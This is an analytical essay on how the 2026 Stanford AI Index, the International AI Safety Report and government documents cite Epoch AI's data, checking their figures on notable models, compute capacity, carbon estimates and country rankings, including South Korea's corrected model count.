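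Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) chapter also credits Epoch AI for charts of AI companies' revenue and annual spending on compute. The revenue chart gives annualised figures of $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic, which the chapter calls "directional rather than precise". The chapter's headline investment total, $581.7 billion in 2025, comes from the data company Quid. A chart of capital spending by cloud companies credits Citi Research, but the only link on that page goes to an Epoch AI Data Insight on the same trend.

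Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) uses Epoch AI for two more charts, one of state-backed supercomputers and one of all model releases by region, bringing the edition's total to at least 24. The chapter on technical performance draws mainly on leaderboards and company announcements, but its bibliography lists three works from Epoch AI, including the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

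The policy chapter's model chart covers Epoch AI's whole database, while the research chapter covers only notable models. Stanford's team explains that the two counts can move in opposite directions because the full database also includes small and obscure models. Even the full count includes no models from sub-Saharan Africa, although a footnote lists six language models made for African languages.

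### Earlier editions and shifting counts

The AI Index has relied on Epoch AI's data since at least its 2023 edition, which used the data to report 32 "significant" machine learning models from industry in 2022 and three from academia. The 2024 edition called such models "notable" and counted 51 from industry, 15 from academia and 21 from collaborations between the two in 2023.

The 2024 edition also published training costs that Stanford's team had estimated with Epoch AI from cloud rental prices. They were $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's database lists 57 million chip-hours for GPT-4, so $78 million works out to about $1.37 an hour. Epoch AI's figure for Llama 2-70B, which was also trained on A100s, implies 64 cents an hour, and at that rate GPT-4's chip-hours would cost about $37 million. The gap again reflects the difference between renting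 chips and owning them. Neither figure includes staff or failed experiments, so $78 million is a poor measure of what OpenAI spent on GPT-4.

The 2026 research chapter has no chart of training costs. The nearest replacement is the economy chapter's chart of compute spending, which covers a company's whole year and includes the cost of running models for customers. The research chapter now covers the environment, beside the Epoch AI data that the carbon estimates use. The 2024 edition discussed it at the end of the chapter on technical performance, according to Fudan University's comparison of the three latest editions.

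Counts for past years change between editions because Epoch AI keeps adding older models. The three categories in the 2024 edition add up to 87 notable models for 2023, but the 2026 edition counts 119. The 2025 edition counted 40 American models for 2024. The 2026 edition must count more than 50 for 2024, because it reports 50 for 2025 and calls that a decline.

These revisions undermine one of the chapter's main findings, that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 (95) than in 2024 (98). Epoch AI has added dozens of models to earlier years after the first count, so a drop of three is small, and the 2025 models have had less time to gather the citations that some of them need to qualify. A better comparison is between the first counts for each year, which show the number of American models rising from 40 to 50.

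### Where the caveats go

Stanford's team explains most of the data's weaknesses somewhere in the edition, but the chapter's opening highlights, which busy readers are most likely to quote, include few of these explanations.

| Figure | Qualification in the text, notes or appendix | Treatment in the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 95 notable models in 2025 | Epoch AI selects models by hand; not a census; snapshot of 12 February 2026 | Gives American and Chinese counts without the qualification |
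| 91.6% of them from industry | As above | "Over 90%", without the qualification |
| 17.1 million H100-equivalents | Inferred from revenue, filings and analysts' reports; some designers covered only from 2024 | Not marked as an estimate |
| 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 | As above | Not marked as an estimate |
| 29.6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity | Rated power of chips sold, multiplied by about 2.5 | Not marked as an estimate |
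| 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent for Grok 4 | Older chip substituted for newer ones; location assumed | Marked as "estimated" |

Some summaries also change the meaning of the figures. The chapter's overview says that "the computing power behind these models" has grown 3.3 times a year, but the figure describes the world's stock of AI chips, most of which were not used to train the 95 models. The edition's overall takeaways call the "notable" models "notable frontier models", though some are far from the frontier, because Epoch AI's rules also count a model as notable for its citations or number of users.

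Those rules also help explain why industry's share is so high, since universities rarely have a large enough training budget or enough users for their models to qualify. Industry does dominate, but the 91.6% figure depends on what Epoch AI chose to count.

A footnote to the training compute charts describes Epoch AI's three estimation methods but not its confidence ratings. The chart comparing American and Chinese models includes both ByteDance's Doubao-pro, whose estimate is rated Speculative in Epoch AI's database, and DeepSeek-V3, whose developer published the inputs for its estimate. The text does warn that the recent comparison "cannot be fully substantiated" because American developers have not reported their compute.

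The published growth rate doesn't follow directly from the chart beside it. The chart's totals rise from 0.28 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2022 to 17.07 million at the end of 2025, a 61-fold increase, or about 3.9-fold a year. This rate is inflated because the running total starts from almost nothing in 2022 and includes Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Nvidia's chips alone grew about 3.2-fold a year from the end of 2023 to September 2025, which is close to the published rate.

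The same chapter includes an independent estimate of AI power demand by Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies the energy use of digital technology. De Vries-Gao puts the demand of AI chips at about 5.2 gigawatts through 2024, close to Epoch AI's 5.4 for the end of that year. For complete systems, including servers and cooling, de Vries-Gao estimates 9.4 gigawatts and Epoch AI estimates 13.5, or 44% more. This gap comes almost entirely from the multiplier used to convert chip power to system power, which is about 1.8 for de Vries-Gao and 2.5 for Epoch AI. Stanford's team presents both sets of figures without comparing them.

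### The missing months of 2025

The 17.1 million total almost certainly leaves out much of the last quarter of 2025. The chart gives running totals in millions of H100-equivalents:

| End of quarter | All designers | Added in quarter | Nvidia | Other four designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 6.88 | 1.90 | 4.69 | 2.19 |
| Q1 2025 | 9.60 | 2.72 | 6.39 | 3.21 |
| Q2 2025 | 12.64 | 3.04 | 8.28 | 4.36 |
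| Q3 2025 | 16.54 | 3.90 | 10.66 | 5.88 |
| Q4 2025 | 17.07 | 0.53 | 11.38 | 5.69 |

Additions fell by 86% in one quarter, during a building boom. In the last column, the total for the other four designers also falls, from 5.88 million to 5.69 million. A running total of chips sold cannot fall, so data for at least one designer must be missing or incomplete in the final quarter.

Nvidia's figure is probably incomplete too. The company's financial quarters end in late October and late January, and it reports results about a month later. If Stanford's team downloaded the chip data around 12 February 2026, when it downloaded the model data, Nvidia had not yet published results covering November and December. Epoch AI's method starts from revenue, so only October would have had firm data. Nvidia's addition for October to December is 30% of its addition in the previous quarter, or roughly one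 month's worth.

The footnote to the capacity figure includes a note that coverage varies by designer but has no warning about the last quarter. If that quarter had matched the one before it, the total would have been about 20.4 million, a fifth higher than the published number. The chart's figure for the end of September 2025, 16.5 million, is safer to use. The error also creates a false slowdown in capacity growth, from 3.3-fold in the year to September to 2.5-fold in the year to December.

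The 29.6-gigawatt power figure has the same problem because it relies on the same chip sales. Estimated capacity rose by 5.3 gigawatts in the third quarter and by 2.3 in the fourth. The figure is compared with New York state's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts, which it would probably have exceeded with a full quarter of data.

### Eighty-four models on one chip

The chapter also misdescribes one of its own charts. It reports that the number of notable models trained on Nvidia's A100 has increased since 2017, "with 84 models trained in 2025". The chart shows a cumulative count, so 84 is the total trained on A100s through 2025.

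The figures cannot be annual counts. The same chart gives 69 models for the older V100 and 28 for the H100. If all of these dated from 2025, the three chips would account for 181 models, but there were only 95 notable models that year.

The chart shows which chips developers have reported using, and it is a weak guide to which chips are in use now. Its counts add up to 317, while the chapter's annual totals since 2017 add up to 691 notable models. At most 46% of the models can therefore appear in the chart, and the rest presumably have no known hardware. Developers of the newest closed models disclose the least, so the count of 28 for the H100 is probably the most understated.

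### How the carbon estimate for Grok 4 works

Epoch AI's figures are only the first ingredient in the estimate that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent. Stanford's team made the estimate itself, using a public calculator that Alexandre Lacoste and colleagues proposed in 2019. The appendix to the 2026 edition describes the steps:

1. Multiply the number of chips by the training time to get chip-hours. These inputs come from Epoch AI's database or from the developer's technical paper.
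2. Multiply by the power of the chip. For newer hardware such as the H100, the team substituted the older A100.
3. Multiply by the carbon emitted per unit of electricity. The team chose the cloud provider from known partnerships and the region from where the developer's staff were based.

The estimate leaves out emissions from making the chips, from idle equipment and from everyday use of the model after release. The team checked the calculator against published emissions figures, but few developers of the largest models publish them.

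The chip substitution lowers the estimate, since Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts and the H100 at 700. The likely effect can be checked for DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek published its 2.788 million chip-hours. Stanford estimates 597 tons for that model. At 400 watts per chip, this implies 0.54 kilograms of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for China's coal-heavy grid. At 700 watts, it would imply 0.31, which is too low for that grid. Stanford therefore seems to have used the A100's power rating for chips that draw 75% more, and the correct figure would be nearer 1,050 tons.

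The same correction would raise Grok 4's emissions to about 127,000 tons. A rough comparison with Llama 3.1 405B gives a similar figure. Meta disclosed emissions of 8,930 tons for that model, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 used about 13 times as much compute, which would mean about 118,000 tons with similar chips, efficiency and electricity. This suggests that 72,816 tons is too low.

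The location rule could also make an estimate too high or too low. Stanford's estimate of 5,184 tons for GPT-4, combined with the 57 million A100-hours in Epoch AI's database, implies 0.23 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, less than half the rate for DeepSeek-V3. A rate that low would fit California, where OpenAI has its offices, but a company's staff and data centres are often in different states. xAI, for example, had offices in California but built its main training cluster in Memphis, Tennessee.

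Epoch AI's own estimate is also uncertain. If Grok 4's chip-hours could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the 72,816 tons becomes a range from about 24,000 to 218,000, before any correction for the chip or the grid. "Very roughly 100,000 tons" would reflect this uncertainty better than a figure given to the nearest ton. The same chart shows Llama 3.1 405B's 8,930 tons in the same style, although that is the developer's own figure.

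### Second-hand citation

A web page about the 2026 edition from the United Nations University, the UN's academic arm, repeats, second-hand, the American and Chinese model counts, the 3.3-fold growth and the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in a passage that does not name Epoch AI. The passage mentions "independently estimated training compute" without identifying who estimated it. Like the chapter highlight, it presents the 17.1 million, with its missing months, as a fact, with no sign that it was an estimate.

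An official who cited that page would be two sources removed from the data, one more than the Council of Economic Advisers was when it cited Our World in Data.

Errors can enter at each step. The policy chapter reports that Europe and Central Asia had 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in 2025. This figure comes from Epoch AI's incomplete data on GPU clusters, and a footnote calls it a "proxy". The chapter's highlight repeats the 44 without the footnote and omits China, which had the most, at 85. It also lists the regions in an order that seems to give Latin America's eight clusters to the Middle East and North Africa. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, then misreported the 44 as the number of nations with such clusters.

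Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), an online digest of the edition, repeats the figures of 72,816 tons and 29.6 gigawatts and equates the first with the yearly emissions of 17,000 cars. It then compares GPT-4o's water use to the drinking needs of 1.2 million people, while the highlight in the research chapter gives 12 million. Epoch AI did not produce the water figure, but the discrepancy shows that a number can change between two pages from the same publisher.

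Second-hand citations also go out of date. Epoch AI can fill in a missing quarter as soon as companies report their results, but the AI Index stays as it was in April 2026, with most of its model data from February. A document that quotes it late in the year repeats any gaps it had then. The AI Index gives the date and original source in its footnotes and chart credits, but a writer who copies only the sentence will leave them out.

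## Country rankings and South Korea's correction

The count of notable models by country is the AI Index figure a government is most likely to quote about itself. On 13 April 2026, South Korea's science ministry used it to announce that the country ranked third in the world, with five models. Ten days later, after asking Stanford to check its count, the ministry announced that the count would rise to eight, with South Korea still third.

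### From a list of models to a league table

Epoch AI decides which models are notable. Stanford's team then credits a model to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there. A paper with authors at institutions in California, Beijing and Singapore therefore adds one full model to each of the three countries' totals.

The table shows what successive editions published. The 2023 column comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which charted only the top ten countries. The 2024 column comes from The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* (2025). The last two columns come from the original and revised versions of the 2026 edition. A dash means the published list omitted the country.

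| Country | 2023 models | 2024 models | 2025 models, data of 12 February 2026 | 2025 models, data of 22 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | 40 | 50 | 59 |
| China | 15 | 15 | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | – | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| France | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 5 | – | – | – |
| Canada | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore | 3 | – | – | 1 |

Countries ranked below China are credited with very few models. In the 2025 edition, a single model was enough for South Korea to share fourth place with Canada, Israel and Saudi Arabia. In 2026, Singapore went from absent from the ranking to joint fourth in ten weeks, also with one model. With counts this low, a country's rank depends on whether Epoch AI's staff had entered one or two particular models by a certain date.

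New models alone also can't explain the differences between the two columns for 2025. In the February data, the country totals add up to 89 for 95 models, so at least six models had no country on the chart. In the April data, they add up to 107 for 102 models, so at least five of the 107 are double counts. The list grew by seven models, but the American, Chinese and South Korean totals grew by a combined 17. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI filled in or changed the countries of models it already listed. If so, the February ranking, which newspapers reported around the world, was missing country data as well as models.

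### Zero, one, five, eight

South Korea's complaint dates to the 2024 edition. Kim Ju-ho, a computer scientist at the Korean university KAIST, wrote that the edition described the country as having "no foundational model" and trailing the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. Kim wrote in *Where is our AI command center?* that the science ministry and some experts questioned the data.

That edition contained two lists, one of which was Epoch AI's list of notable models. Egypt came last on its chart, with two models, so South Korea's absence meant that it had one or none. The other list covered foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. Stanford had compiled that list itself, in a database called Ecosystem Graphs, and Stanford HAI conceded in a footnote that it might underreport models from "certain nations like South Korea and China". The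 complaint seems to have combined the two lists, since Kim's phrase fits Stanford's and the comparison with Egypt fits Epoch AI's. At least part of the embarrassment therefore probably came from data that Epoch AI had not collected.

The 2025 edition counted one Korean model, Exaone 3.5 from LG AI Research, and The Asia Business Daily called this a partial redemption after the "humiliating" zero. In July 2025, Epoch AI added three more LG models to its list. The Asia Business Daily reported in *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI* that Stanford was known to consult that list, and treated the additions as a good sign for the government's goal of making South Korea one of the "top three AI powers".

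The April 2026 edition seemed to show that South Korea had reached that goal early. The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026) quoted the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, as saying that national support was "already producing results" under a fairly new government. In DigitalToday's fuller version of his remarks, Bae credited the government's computing infrastructure and its programme to secure Korean-made models.

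The ministry nevertheless thought the count too low. On 23 April it announced that there had been omissions and that Stanford would correct them after the ministry requested further verification. DigitalToday (2026) listed the eight models:

- K-EXAONE, EXAONE 4.0, EXAONE Path 2.0 and EXAONE Deep, all from LG AI Research
- Solar Open 100B, from the start-up Upstage
- VARCO, from NC AI
- A.X K1, from SK Telecom
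- HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B, from Naver Cloud

LG has four models in both versions of the 2026 edition, so the three additions must have come from the other four companies, one of which was presumably in the original count. Those four companies' models, like K-EXAONE, came out of a government project to develop Korean foundation models. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) reported that all five of the project's models were now in the index. All three additions came from a project run by the ministry that had asked for the check.

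Stanford's team made the change after rechecking Epoch AI's database on 22 April, the day before the ministry's announcement. Epoch AI may have added the three models because of the ministry's inquiry or as part of its routine work since February. The second explanation is plausible because the same check also found nine more American models and five more Chinese ones, and neither government is known to have complained.

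The correction was probably right, but the ministry overstated what it meant. According to The Asia Business Daily, the ministry said that the performance of Korean models was "now being recognized at a global level". Epoch AI's rules don't require good performance. A model from late 2025 could hardly have collected enough citations by April, so the Korean models probably qualified through one of the other tests. If that test was training cost, a government could get a model to qualify by paying for enough chips, even if the model performed poorly.

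### What the revision left alone

The revised edition's research chapter still opens by stating that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, although the April data has 102 models for 2025 and 98 for 2024. Stanford HAI also kept the claim that releases fell "across all major geographic areas". It corrected the chapter's water figure from the needs of 12 million people to those of 1.2 million, but did not change the total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which has missing months.

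Older copies also remained in use. *한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제* (Kwon, 2026), an analysis of the 2026 edition by POSRI, the research institute of the steelmaker POSCO, still gave South Korea five models when it was published on 29 May, five weeks after the correction.

By August the ministry could cite Epoch AI directly, without waiting for Stanford. It announced that Epoch AI had listed the newest models of all four teams then in the project: K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2, Solar Open2 250B and Motif-3, the last from a newer entrant, Motif Technologies. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a law firm's note on the announcement, reports that only the United States, China and South Korea had any notable models from 2026 at that point. The ministry presented this as evidence of world-class competitiveness. It supplies the teams with GPUs and data and eliminates some of them after reviews every six months,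 so a listing by an outside body helps justify the spending.

The list is also suspect because it includes only three countries, which would mean that no developer in France, Britain, Canada or Israel had released a notable model in more than seven months. Epoch AI had announced in January that it would track frontier models more closely in 2026 and other models less closely, which probably explains some of the gap.

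### Countries that did not complain

The February data missed 3 of the 8 South Korean models eventually counted (38%), compared with 15% of American models and 14% of Chinese models. One case can't establish that smaller countries are always undercounted by more, but this gap is what one would expect if a few people with limited time look hardest at the best-known developers.

A second check comes from Germany, where an expert commission used Epoch AI's data to count notable models from 2023 to 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the commission found nine German models and 250 American ones. The first counts in Stanford's three editions add up to five for Germany and 151 for the United States. The commission may have credited joint work differently, but later additions to the database are the obvious reason for most of the increase. On this evidence, a first count includes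 little more than half of the models the database eventually contains, whether a country has many models or few.

Europe's count fell most sharply. The 2024 edition credited the European Union and the United Kingdom with 25 notable models for 2023 and noted that together they had overtaken China. The 2026 edition gives Europe two for 2025, against 35 for China in the revised data. Some of the fall is real, since companies have displaced universities and Europe has few large AI companies. But recent academic models have also had little time to gather the citations that would qualify them as notable. Britain's single model for 2025 looks low, given that Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. Stanford's charts of organisations put DeepMind's work under Google, and if the country data do the same, British models will appear as American.

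South Korea was unusually well placed to notice an omission because its state-funded Software Policy & Research Institute had been analysing Epoch AI's data directly since at least February 2025, when it published a survey of the world's largest models, *글로벌 초거대 AI 모델 현황 분석(2024년 조사)* (Bong, 2025). A later study by the institute, described in The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Has the Highest Share of Open-Source AI Models*, counted 948 well-known models in Epoch AI's data as of November 2025. The United States had 634, China 133 and South Korea 17, which put it tenth. South Korea therefore ranks third in the same database for one year and tenth for all years together. The study also ranked it first in the world for its share of open-source models, with 10 out of 17.

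Countries without such an institute, or without a minister who has promised a top-three place, have less reason to check their counts. Some are probably undercounted, but no independent census shows by how much.

### Computing power by country

Rankings by computing power have a similar weakness, because they too depend on what outsiders can find. Pilz and colleagues built the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* from company announcements, existing lists and automated web searches. They included a system if it stood on a single campus, used chips suited to training AI and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started up. The dataset covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They estimated that the United States had about 75% of total performance in March 2025 and China had about 15%.

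They estimated that the dataset covers 10–20% of world capacity, but coverage varies widely. It includes about half of Meta's computing power, none of Apple's, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. It probably covers government machines much better than company ones, because governments publish more. They warned that adding one system could significantly change the overall distribution, but considered the split between countries reliable because they had checked it against other data.

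They were less confident in the Chinese trend. In their data, China's share doubled from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell to 15%. They weren't sure whether the peak was real or a result of low coverage.

China's 15% share also depends on the unit. The headline split is based on chip speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The paper also gives totals in H100-equivalents, which use the lowest precision that each chip supports, usually 8-bit. These totals are 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. China has 11% of the three combined, so its share of the world total must be lower. The American lead over China is about five to one in 16-bit speed and nearly eight to one in H100-equivalents, probably because the Chinese systems in the dataset contain more chips that gain less from lower precision than the H100 does.

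This helps explain why Epoch AI's later estimate from customs records gave China only about 10%. *Compute Forecast*, a projection of computing power by region, cites a third Epoch AI figure, 11.5%, which comes from Epoch AI's data on chip owners and measures chips by power use. The 14 or 15% that official documents quote for China is therefore at the high end of Epoch AI's estimates. All these estimates could still miss smuggled chips.

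### Two official uses of the split

Haag's October 2025 note for the Federal Reserve gives figures of 74 percent for the United States, 14 percent for China and 4.8 percent for the European Union. Its coverage warning appears under the chart, while the text describes the United States as "controlling" 74 percent of "global high-end AI compute". The note thus treats a share of the systems in a sample as a share of the world's, and the location of the machines as control over them. Pilz and colleagues had cautioned that a system's location does not establish who owns or uses it, since customers can rent many systems remotely.

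In an appendix, but not in the main text, Haag describes indicators of China's high-end computing power as "unreliable" and adds that smuggling may lead to underestimates. The appendix also mentions local reports from March 2025 that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources stood idle. The 14 percent figure could therefore understate the chips China has and overstate the chips it uses.

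In Germany, *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer, 2025) used the same data to recommend how much AI computing power the country should build by the end of 2028. Philip Fox and Daniel Privitera work at the KIRA Center, a think tank, and Monika Schnitzer chairs the German government's council of economic advisers. The digital ministry has the report on its website, and KIRA filed a version in the German parliament's lobby register. Fox later told Epoch AI that the team had "relied heavily" on its cluster database and that the report had informed conversations with senior policymakers.

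The summary states, without a source or qualification, that less than 2% of the world's AI computing power is in Germany. The main text repeats the figure and credits Epoch AI. Only a chart caption mentions the dataset's 10–20% coverage, and the same caption calls the dataset representative.

For Germany that is doubtful. Fox and colleagues list six existing German systems with a combined 27,000 H100-equivalents, all at research centres or universities. One of them, Jupiter in Jülich, accounts for 87% of the total. Pilz and colleagues' dataset covers public machines like these best and misses most American capacity, which belongs to companies, so comparisons within it tend to overstate Germany's share. Epoch AI's chip sales data put the world total at 12.6 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, and the six systems come to about 0.2% of that. Germany's true share is higher, because the list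 leaves out commercial cloud data centres. "Less than 2%" is still correct, but Germany's position may be considerably worse than it suggests.

The report's ranking of future capacity has weaker support because it adds systems that companies and governments have only announced. Britain moved into the second of four groups because of one announced plan to install 120,000 Nvidia chips. Germany stayed in the third group, alongside Brazil, Russia and Vietnam. The largest planned system, in Abu Dhabi, would have about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than the AI Index counted worldwide at the end of 2025. Fox and colleagues acknowledge under their table that some of these entries rely on unofficial reports.

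The German expert commission used a similar figure, about 26,000 H100-equivalents, for the country's existing machines. The Decoder reported the limitation along with the number, describing the figure as the capacity "publicly documented" in large German data centres.

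## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to a joint scientific assessment of advanced AI. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and the British government publishes it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts who comment on drafts. The latest edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026.

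The International AI Safety Report mostly summarises other people's research, and its figures on computing power, data and cost come almost entirely from Epoch AI. A policymaker could easily mistake one organisation's figure for the joint judgement of experts from 30 countries.

### Where the references cluster

The 2026 edition has 1,451 references, numbered in order of first citation. The first 968 cover the chapters on capabilities and risks and the start of the chapter on risk management. Epoch AI published, or its staff co-wrote, 26 of these. Twenty of the 26 first appear in one section, "Capabilities by 2030", where they make up 22% of the 89 newly cited works. Epoch AI's share of the other 879 is less than 1%.

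The 26 entries differ in kind:

- seven web pages that Epoch AI keeps updating, such as its model database
- seven web reports and blog posts
- six academic papers, two of which are versions of the same paper
- three Data Insights
- three newsletter essays, which can be speculative

Bengio and colleagues cite one of the newsletter essays for the statement that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, and they sensibly add "likely". The citations of live pages are a bigger problem. The report cites *Machine Learning Trends*, Epoch AI's page of current growth rates, for its claims about the growth of compute, the feasibility of further growth and the cost of training. The reference gives only the year 2025 and no access date, so anyone who follows the link later may find different numbers and won't know whether the report made a mistake or Epoch AI revised its estimate.

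Epoch AI also supplied three of the five charts in the two sections on current and future capabilities. These three charts show benchmark scores from 2023 to 2025, the compute used to train leading models since 2012, and the revenue of the main AI companies. According to the compute chart's caption, the largest training runs have "likely exceeded" 10²⁶ FLOP. This is a safe statement because Epoch AI rates its estimate for Grok 3 as Confident, and even a value three times lower would be about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

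### The claims and their sources

The section on 2030 also draws on METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. The table lists the main claims and their reference numbers. The last claim comes from the International Energy Agency, which also supplied data for the AI Index.

| Claim | References | Producer |
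|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models grows about 5-fold a year | 204, 205 | Epoch AI |
| These models could use 3,000 times today's compute by 2030 | 204, 205 | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency improves 2- to 6-fold a year | 199 | Epoch AI and co-authors |
| Training datasets grow 2.5-fold a year | 206 | Epoch AI and co-authors |
| Compute can keep growing at current rates until about 2030 | 204, 208 | Epoch AI |
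| Frontier training runs cost about $500 million, and the next generation will cost $1–10 billion | 204, 226 | Epoch AI |
| Research and development takes most of AI companies' compute spending | 211 | Epoch AI |
| One AI company may own 10–40% of the world's data centre AI chips | 208 | Epoch AI |
| Chip production would allow 100,000 times GPT-4's training compute by 2030 | 208 | Epoch AI |
| The public internet holds about 10¹³ tokens of high-quality text | 267 | Epoch AI and co-authors |
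| The largest training runs will need 4–16 gigawatts in 2030 | 60, 274 | Epoch AI and co-authors |
| American power supply can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts | 275 | Epoch AI |
| Two planned data centres will reach 1.2 and more than 2 gigawatts | 210, 274 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems | 281 | Epoch AI |
| The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months | 98 | METR |
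| There is a 50% chance that AI will solve 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 | 212 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI will use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030 | 212 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI will use about as much electricity as Austria or Finland by 2026 | 273 | International Energy Agency |

The first fourteen claims cite only Epoch AI's work. Twelve of them state a quantity, so they are sole-source claims. The Council of Economic Advisers' report, which covers AI's economics at greater length, has six sole-source claims.

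In the running text of the section, Bengio and colleagues name Epoch AI once, beside the FrontierMath scores. Elsewhere they attribute its findings to "a 2024 study", "one study", "current estimates" and "analyses of constraints". They do name the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, whose four scenarios for 2030 also appear in the section. A reader who doesn't check the citations would probably assume that several research groups had reached these conclusions.

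### Three figures for compute in 2030

Bengio and colleagues give three different figures for the growth of training compute. In the box of key information that opens the section, they write that it "could grow 125-fold by 2030". In the main text, they write that the largest models could use "roughly 3,000 times more compute" than today. In the technical supplement, they project 10,000-fold growth between GPT-4 and 2030.

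The 3,000 figure is five years of fivefold growth (5⁵ = 3,125). One source for the fivefold rate is an Epoch AI article whose title gives a range of "4-5x per Year". Fourfold growth over the same five years would give about 1,000.

The 10,000-fold figure comes from *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether chips, power and data will limit growth. It fits a slower growth rate than the main text uses. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the start of 2030, fourfold annual growth would multiply compute by about 12,000, and fivefold growth would multiply it by about 57,000.

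The 125-fold figure has no reference. It equals three years of fivefold annual growth (5³), so whoever calculated it probably used three years instead of the five in the main text. Over five years, a 125-fold increase would be only 2.6-fold a year.

Converting the three figures into FLOP makes them comparable. The table below uses Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, whose training run was the largest known when the 2026 edition came out. The last column is the power that a 100-day run would need on H100 chips if each chip ran at 40% utilisation and drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling.

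| Figure | Starting point | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Power on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125-fold | Grok 4 (assumed) | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 26 gigawatts |
| 10,000-fold | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁹ | 86 gigawatts |
| 3,000-fold | Grok 4 | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | 610 gigawatts |

The real power needs would be lower, because chips in 2030 will do more work per watt than the H100, which dates from 2022. The largest runs in 2030 are expected to need 4–16 gigawatts, according to the same section. Staying within 16 gigawatts would require chips 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 for the 125-fold figure, about 5 times for the 10,000-fold figure, and 38 times for the 3,000-fold figure. A fivefold gain seems plausible, but a 38-fold gain does not, even if developers train for longer and use less precise arithmetic.

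The 3,000-fold figure is also close to the limit set by chip production. A run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute would take 2.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach that level around September 2030. The conclusion that chip production won't stop current growth before 2030 therefore holds comfortably at fourfold annual growth but only narrowly at fivefold.

Of the three, the 10,000-fold figure has the best support, because it has a fixed starting point and is backed by a study. It measures growth from GPT-4, and is equivalent to about 420-fold growth from Grok 4. By comparison, the headline figure of 125 is too low and the main text's 3,000 is too high. The Grok 4 estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, but that is much less than the 24-fold difference between the headline and main-text figures.

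### Other figures that do not fit

The section on challenges for policymakers contains another arithmetical problem, about algorithmic efficiency, the amount of compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Bengio and colleagues write that if progress continues at the upper bound of current estimates, models could match today's capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. The upper bound is sixfold a year, which compounds to about 1,300-fold over four years and 7,800-fold over five. A 10- to 100-fold saving over five years needs only 1.6- to 2.5-fold annual progress, around the bottom of the range of estimates.

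This matters because the passage warns regulators that rules should still work if developers come to need far fewer resources, and the true upper bound makes that warning much stronger. The report also treats the range differently in two places. The box of key information says training methods are "projected" to become two to six times more efficient each year, while the part for policymakers explains that the studies suggest about threefold a year from past data and cannot rule out anything from twofold to sixfold.

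The report's estimate of the internet's high-quality text, 10¹³ (10 trillion) tokens, is almost certainly too low. The report says models are "already training on datasets approaching this limit", but Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion, both above the supposed limit. The estimate also conflicts with Epoch AI's projection, which the AI Index repeats, that developers could run out of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI could hardly have projected those dates from a stock that a 2024 model had already exceeded, so the 10¹³ is probably a mistake in summarising the paper.

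The International AI Safety Report puts the cost of "current frontier AI training runs" at about $500 million, citing a Data Insight about a single model, Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million to train. That was the largest known run, so other frontier models probably cost less. If costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate that the Council of Economic Advisers took from Epoch AI, the largest run would reach $1 billion around May 2026 and $10 billion around the end of 2028. The report's range for "next-generation" models, $1 billion to $10 billion, therefore covers more than two and a half years of growth.

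The statement that research and development takes up most of AI companies' compute spending goes beyond its source in the same way. The cited article is titled *Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments*, so it covers one company in one year. Other developers may well spend similarly, but the article isn't evidence of that.

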